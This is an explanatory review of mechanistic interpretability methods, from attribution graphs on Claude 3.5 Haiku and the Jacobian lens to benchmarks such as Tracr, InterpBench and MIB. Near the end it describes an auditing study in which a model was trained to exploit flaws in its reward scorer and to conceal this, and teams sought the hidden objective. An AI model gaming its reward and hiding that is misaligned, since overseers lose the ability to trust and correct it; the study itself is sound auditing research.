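In an *attribution graph*, each arrow stands for one term in the sum that makes up a feature's input. If a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error node, the two features account for five-sixths of its input. The remaining sixth can't be traced further back, because error nodes have no arrows leading into them.

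### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then the lightweight commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first have identified the state as Texas. The graph showed both a chain from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

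The researchers sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Texas", then measured the effects of changing each group in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the "Texas" group and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

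The method guaranteed some of the agreement with the graph because it holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer. Features before that layer respond as the graph predicts, whatever the model would otherwise have done, so Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on the model's answers as evidence.

The answers establish the effect claim for this prompt. They also support the information claim, because general damage would not explain why California features produce California's capital. The mechanism claim has partial support. The inhibition experiment indicates that "Dallas" features drive "Texas" features, and the swap shows that the state features can determine the answer. But the researchers inhibited features by setting their activity to a negative multiple of its usual value, and a transcoder feature's activity is never negative in normal use. The swap also doesn't show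 how much of the model's usual preference for "Austin" comes through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut. Under the survey's standard, stronger evidence of a mechanism includes tests of such alternative pathways.

### How often the graphs help, and what they leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure reflects their own judgment and doesn't measure how many of the graphs are correct. They present the published cases as successes and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas case therefore shows that Haiku can reason in two steps, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

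In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence the graphs assigned to pairs of features with how much ablating the first feature changed the second in the original model. Ranking the pairs by each measure gave a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order. They also made the same edits in the original model and the corrected replacement model. The resulting changes were similar one layer later (cosine similarity about 0.8) but diverged considerably over further layers, so short sections of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

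Some graphs leave out the main part of the computation because they take attention as given. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which induction heads would explain. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows a feature marking option B as correct but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

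Error nodes make a model's behaviour hard to trace on unusual prompts. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious gap for developers because jailbreaks often use unusual text. The graphs also show only active features by default, although a behaviour may depend on a feature staying inactive. Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding no problem in a model with their present methods would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

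The labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several addition features when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they took a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could check these labels unusually thoroughly by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support the separate pathways but not the explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

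### When another dictionary gives different features

A graph's parts come from one trained dictionary, and a different dictionary may produce different parts. Lin and Liu describe experiments by Leask and colleagues (2025), who trained dictionaries of different sizes (sparse autoencoders) on the same model and inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one. Many of the larger dictionary's features also decomposed into combinations of the smaller one's features, as "Einstein" might break down into "scientist", "German" and "famous".

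Results can also depend on how many features an autoencoder can use at a time. The survey reports an artificial test with 128 known features, in which one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with a limit of 20, but only 23.4% with a limit of 50.

Lin and Liu conclude that if there is no single correct dictionary, attributing causal behaviour to individual features is unjustified. This is too strong for claims about effects, because the effect of editing activations along a feature's direction doesn't depend on which dictionary supplied the direction. They also say that without a single correct dictionary, the choice of dictionary would be arbitrary up to a rotation, but most rotations would make the features much less sparse.

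Information claims are more vulnerable. One of the Texas features in Haiku responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with the Dallas question. A researcher who edited only that feature might wrongly conclude that the model makes little use of Texas as an intermediate step. The claim that one feature is *the* intermediate step is weaker still, since another dictionary might divide that step among several features.

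Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features in larger transcoders also tended to be less general. They reply that useful concepts exist at several levels of detail, so researchers should group related features now and develop hierarchical dictionaries later. Some newer autoencoders already nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

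Grouping related features is a good way to handle differences between dictionaries in the Dallas case, because the claim that Haiku uses a representation of Texas does not depend on whether the dictionary has three Texas features or thirty. But grouping by hand lets researchers choose a set that fits their hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing the groups before they measured the effects. Repeating the experiment with a second dictionary and a written rule for grouping would be a stronger test.

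The type of dictionary can also change the apparent mechanism. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may omit steps that the original model takes, and regrouping features would not restore them. Training penalises active features, so it can favour one feature that writes to many layers over a chain of features that follows the original computation.

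Researchers outside Anthropic can examine these problems too. Neuronpedia, a website with tools for exploring features, describes replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can avoid choosing a dictionary by training a model whose own neurons are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods that build interpretability into a network. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI applied it to transformers, forcing most of the weights to zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they searched for a small part of the network that could still do the task when they set everything else to its average activation.

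One task was to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, early neurons detect the opening mark and distinguish single from double quotes, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. The circuit could do the task without the rest of the network, and removing its few connections made the network fail.

This evidence comes closer to establishing a mechanism claim than the Dallas study does, because the parts and connections belong to the model itself and there are no error nodes. But the claim covers only the sparse model. Sparse training makes a model less capable for its size, and the networks were far smaller than commercial ones. An ordinary model might close quotations differently, so researchers would have to compare the two mechanisms before applying the result to it.

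### Swapping unspoken steps

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested intermediate steps in larger models without training a dictionary. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the residual stream h_ℓ affects the final layer, and averaged the result over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

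The *Jacobian lens* combines J_ℓ with the weights that turn the final layer's output into token scores, which gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. On average, strengthening the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to write "spider", immediately or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 factual prompts of this kind, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative made the answer matching that alternative the most likely one 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

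A "spider" direction might work only because it also partly encodes the answer "8". To check this, the researchers swapped the directions for the answers as well. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

They also represented each concept without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. They split this average into a part built from up to 25 lens directions, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows how often each swap produced the predicted answer on 90 prompts.

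| What they swapped | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60 |
| The lens part of the separate representation | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6 |

The remainder contained most of the variance but had little effect unless it could change the lens part in later layers. This is good evidence for an information claim, and it identifies part of the route to the answer. One reason for caution is that the researchers defined the lens directions by their effect on outputs, so some of the directions' advantage over the remainder follows from that definition.

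Another experiment makes it less likely that the directions simply force words into the output. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions in the question. After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The "Spanish" direction was active at similar rates in both tasks, so similar activity can affect the output in one task but not another.

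The researchers also suppressed the strongest lens directions more generally. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this damaged flexible reasoning but left most basic abilities intact. In the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

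The claim about mechanism is still incomplete, because the swaps show that later layers use "ant" but not how they get from "ant" to 6. The swaps also fail often. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and they did poorly on number words. The model may process small numbers by another route, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The vocabulary fixes the list of directions, so two researchers studying the same model will at least start with the same list, but the basic lens has no direction for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

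## Evidence from networks whose workings are known

When a swap fails in a large language model, researchers often can't tell whether their method missed the mechanism or the model works in some other way. They can test how far to trust a method by trying it on a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, and interpretability researchers have since built neural networks for the same purpose.

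### A transistor for Donkey Kong

The MOS 6502 is a computer chip from the 1970s, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. Engineers understand it completely, from its 3,510 switching transistors up to the circuits that add numbers and fetch instructions. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip exact enough to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games each, and 186 stopped only one.

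Each of those 186 transistors belongs to a simple circuit, such as an adder, that any program can use, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Breaking the subtraction circuit would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that did the same. The claims about what disabling each transistor did were all true, but it was a mistake to infer a transistor's function from the behaviour that stopped without it. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

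Recordings were misleading too. Some transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some connections and missed others.

The chip is an unfairly hard test in one respect. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in the program on the game cartridge, so no study of the transistors alone could have found the difference. A neural network's weights contain both its general machinery and what it has learned about particular tasks, so researchers have a better chance of finding parts that serve one task. But the warning about ablation still applies. If ablating a head disrupts refusals but none of five other behaviours, the head may do something general that only refusals depend on among the six behaviours tested.

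### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble what transformers do. Operations that treat each token separately become MLPs, and operations that move information between tokens become attention heads. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so researchers know exactly where the network stores it.

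One example computes what share of the characters so far are "x", the same task on which Miller and colleagues compared types of ablation. For the input "xacx", the compiled network works as follows:

1. An MLP writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these values over the positions so far, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The network also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing, because the architecture always alternates the two. A good method should find the two working parts and leave out the idle ones. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that its method, ACDC, fully recovered the circuits of toy models when it used zero ablation. ACDC works backwards from the output, cutting each connection in turn and leaving it out if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold.

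Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. To make theirs more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that reduced the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In the "x" example, they could go from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting performance. In a network that sorts numbers, however, even this limited training changed the mechanism, so the known description of it was partly wrong. The original network recorded each number's destination with a separate dimension for every position, so the third of five places was (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed network seemed to use a single dimension whose value stood for the position. It still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's.

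### Training a network to follow a circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary-looking networks to follow a known circuit. They assigned each part of the circuit to a part of the new network, made the same interchange interventions in both, and penalised the network whenever the two outputs differed.

This is not enough by itself, because the network can also use parts outside the circuit. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and its output is the sum of three parts: A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A belongs to the circuit. Copying A from a run with x = 2 into a run with x = 1 gives 8 + 1 − 1 = 8, as the circuit predicts. But copying only B gives 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, although the output should stay at 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the parts outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

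The collection contains 86 small networks: 85 follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for choosing between two names. In the 16 main networks, swapping or mean-ablating a part outside the circuit had almost no effect, but zero ablation sometimes had a large effect. In one network, setting the median outside part to zero changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

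This is partly because the training lets parts outside the planted circuit contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes and swaps do not. A method for finding everything the network needs could therefore reasonably identify a different circuit from the planted one.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. For each method, they calculated the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, a measure called AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ACDC did better than a method that learns which parts to keep, scoring higher in about 74% of comparisons between the two (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found little difference between these methods.

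Circuits identified by hand are a poor standard for evaluating other methods, because a method could score lower for finding something real that the human analysts had missed. When Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the name task, some heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The first layer's MLP affected nearly every answer, but the circuit didn't cover MLPs.

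### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison with two tracks. One tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The tasks are arithmetic, choosing between names and two kinds of multiple-choice question, and the second track adds an existing test about cities. The models are GPT-2 small and three newer language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true mechanisms in these four models, so the benchmark mostly measures how well a method's answer predicts the effects of interventions. The exception is a fifth network, which the researchers trained to follow a known circuit for the name task.

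In the circuit track, the score of a circuit C depends on m, the model's preference for one answer over another:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit, then f is 6/8, or 0.75. Each method produces circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The *circuit performance ratio* averages f over these sizes, and the *circuit-model distance* averages the gap between f and 1. If two circuits score 0.8 and 1.2, their average of 1 looks perfect, but their average gap is 0.2, so the second metric reflects the excess recovery that worried Miller and colleagues.

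The table gives the gap for the name task in two of the language models and the AUROC for the network with the planted circuit.

| Method | Gap, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Gap, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Estimating those effects from gradients | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
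| Better gradient estimate, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Better gradient estimate, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Comparing what parts write and read, with no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Mueller and colleagues give their top overall ranking to the gradient estimate that varies the inputs. A gradient estimate predicts the effect of a large change from the effect of a tiny one, and the better versions average gradients taken at several points between two inputs or activations.

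The last column is the most important for judging claims about mechanisms, and its results differ from those in the other two. Patching each connection measures its effect exactly and had the smallest gap in GPT-2 small, but it did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together. The method with no interventions was little better than random in Qwen-2.5 but competitive on the planted circuit. One planted network is too few to establish a general pattern, but a method that finds circuits with good scores doesn't necessarily find the right connections.

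The benchmark's method of averaging over circuit sizes also makes some methods look better than they are. The average weights each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with more than half of the model's connections account for half the score. A method whose circuits recover nothing with fewer than 2% of the connections and everything with more would have a gap of only about 0.01. A tiny gap therefore doesn't show that a method can find a circuit small enough to understand.

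### Sparse autoencoder features against plain neurons

In the second track, a method proposes a variable by specifying a location and a way of dividing up the activations there. The benchmark then checks whether swapping that variable changes the model's answer as an algorithm predicts. The table shows the percentage of swaps that did so, averaged over layers.

| Units | Position of the right answer to a science question, Gemma 2 | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 | Carried digit in addition, Llama 3.1 |
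|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole activation | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Here "neurons" means the separate numbers in an activation. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons, and often worse, even though the same procedure selected the best units of each kind. This counts against the assumption that the features are closer to the model's own variables. However, the result covers only variables that researchers had chosen in advance, and people often use autoencoders to discover variables they had not thought of. The result also depends on the particular autoencoders tested, which other groups had trained and released.

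Distributed alignment search came first, which Mueller and colleagues find unsurprising because it is the only method that learns its directions from the algorithm's answers. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams in the benchmark's 2025 competition improved substantially on this track by using non-linear maps. The higher scores may not mean better descriptions of the model, since Sutter and colleagues used such maps to match even untrained networks to algorithms. For the name task, the benchmark's private test uses new names and objects, which makes memorisation less likely. Running every entry on an untrained copy of the model would be a useful addition.

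The competition's results for circuits are easier to interpret. Combining several methods helped, and so did filtering out components whose effects were unstable.

The low scores for the carried digit show that it is harder to grade the methods without a known answer. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so people carry a 1. Mueller and colleagues leave open that the methods may have failed to find this variable in Llama, that Llama may add without carrying, or that it may represent the variable non-linearly.

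### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers can also train a known behavior into a full-scale language model without choosing which components will produce it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to the training data, did not.

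The successful teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. It also tested a different kind of claim from the circuit benchmarks, since a team could win by describing the model's objective correctly without knowing which components produced it.

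### Are planted mechanisms too tidy?

The main objection to all these tests is that a method may work on a planted mechanism and fail on a learned one. Compiled networks give each variable its own directions, while trained networks often seem to represent many features in overlapping directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* adds that compiled networks often have more layers than necessary and that they use all-or-nothing attention. The InterpBench networks have weights more like those of ordinary networks, but each performs a single task, and the planted circuit consists of whole heads and MLPs.

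The usual reply is that a method must work on easy cases before it can be trusted on hard ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods which can't recover the circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results in the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues rightly treat passing tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

The argument from failure is weaker because it assumes that the planted case is easier in every way that matters. Gupta and colleagues found that their training left the networks with very small gradients, which might explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods could work better on ordinary networks, which have larger gradients. A failure on a planted network is a good reason to find out what went wrong before using the method elsewhere, but it doesn't by itself rule the method out.

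A benchmark can also mark a correct answer as wrong if, as Williams and colleagues suggest, a network need not have one true decomposition. For example, a method that splits one planted head into two directions might describe the network well but still receive a lower score. Researchers can address this by testing whether the method's answer predicts the effects of new interventions as well as the planted one does.

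More realistic tests would need mechanisms that are messy in known ways. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to implement many circuits at once. Researchers could also plant a backup head or a dormant pathway, since both have misled studies of ordinary networks, and see which methods detect it.
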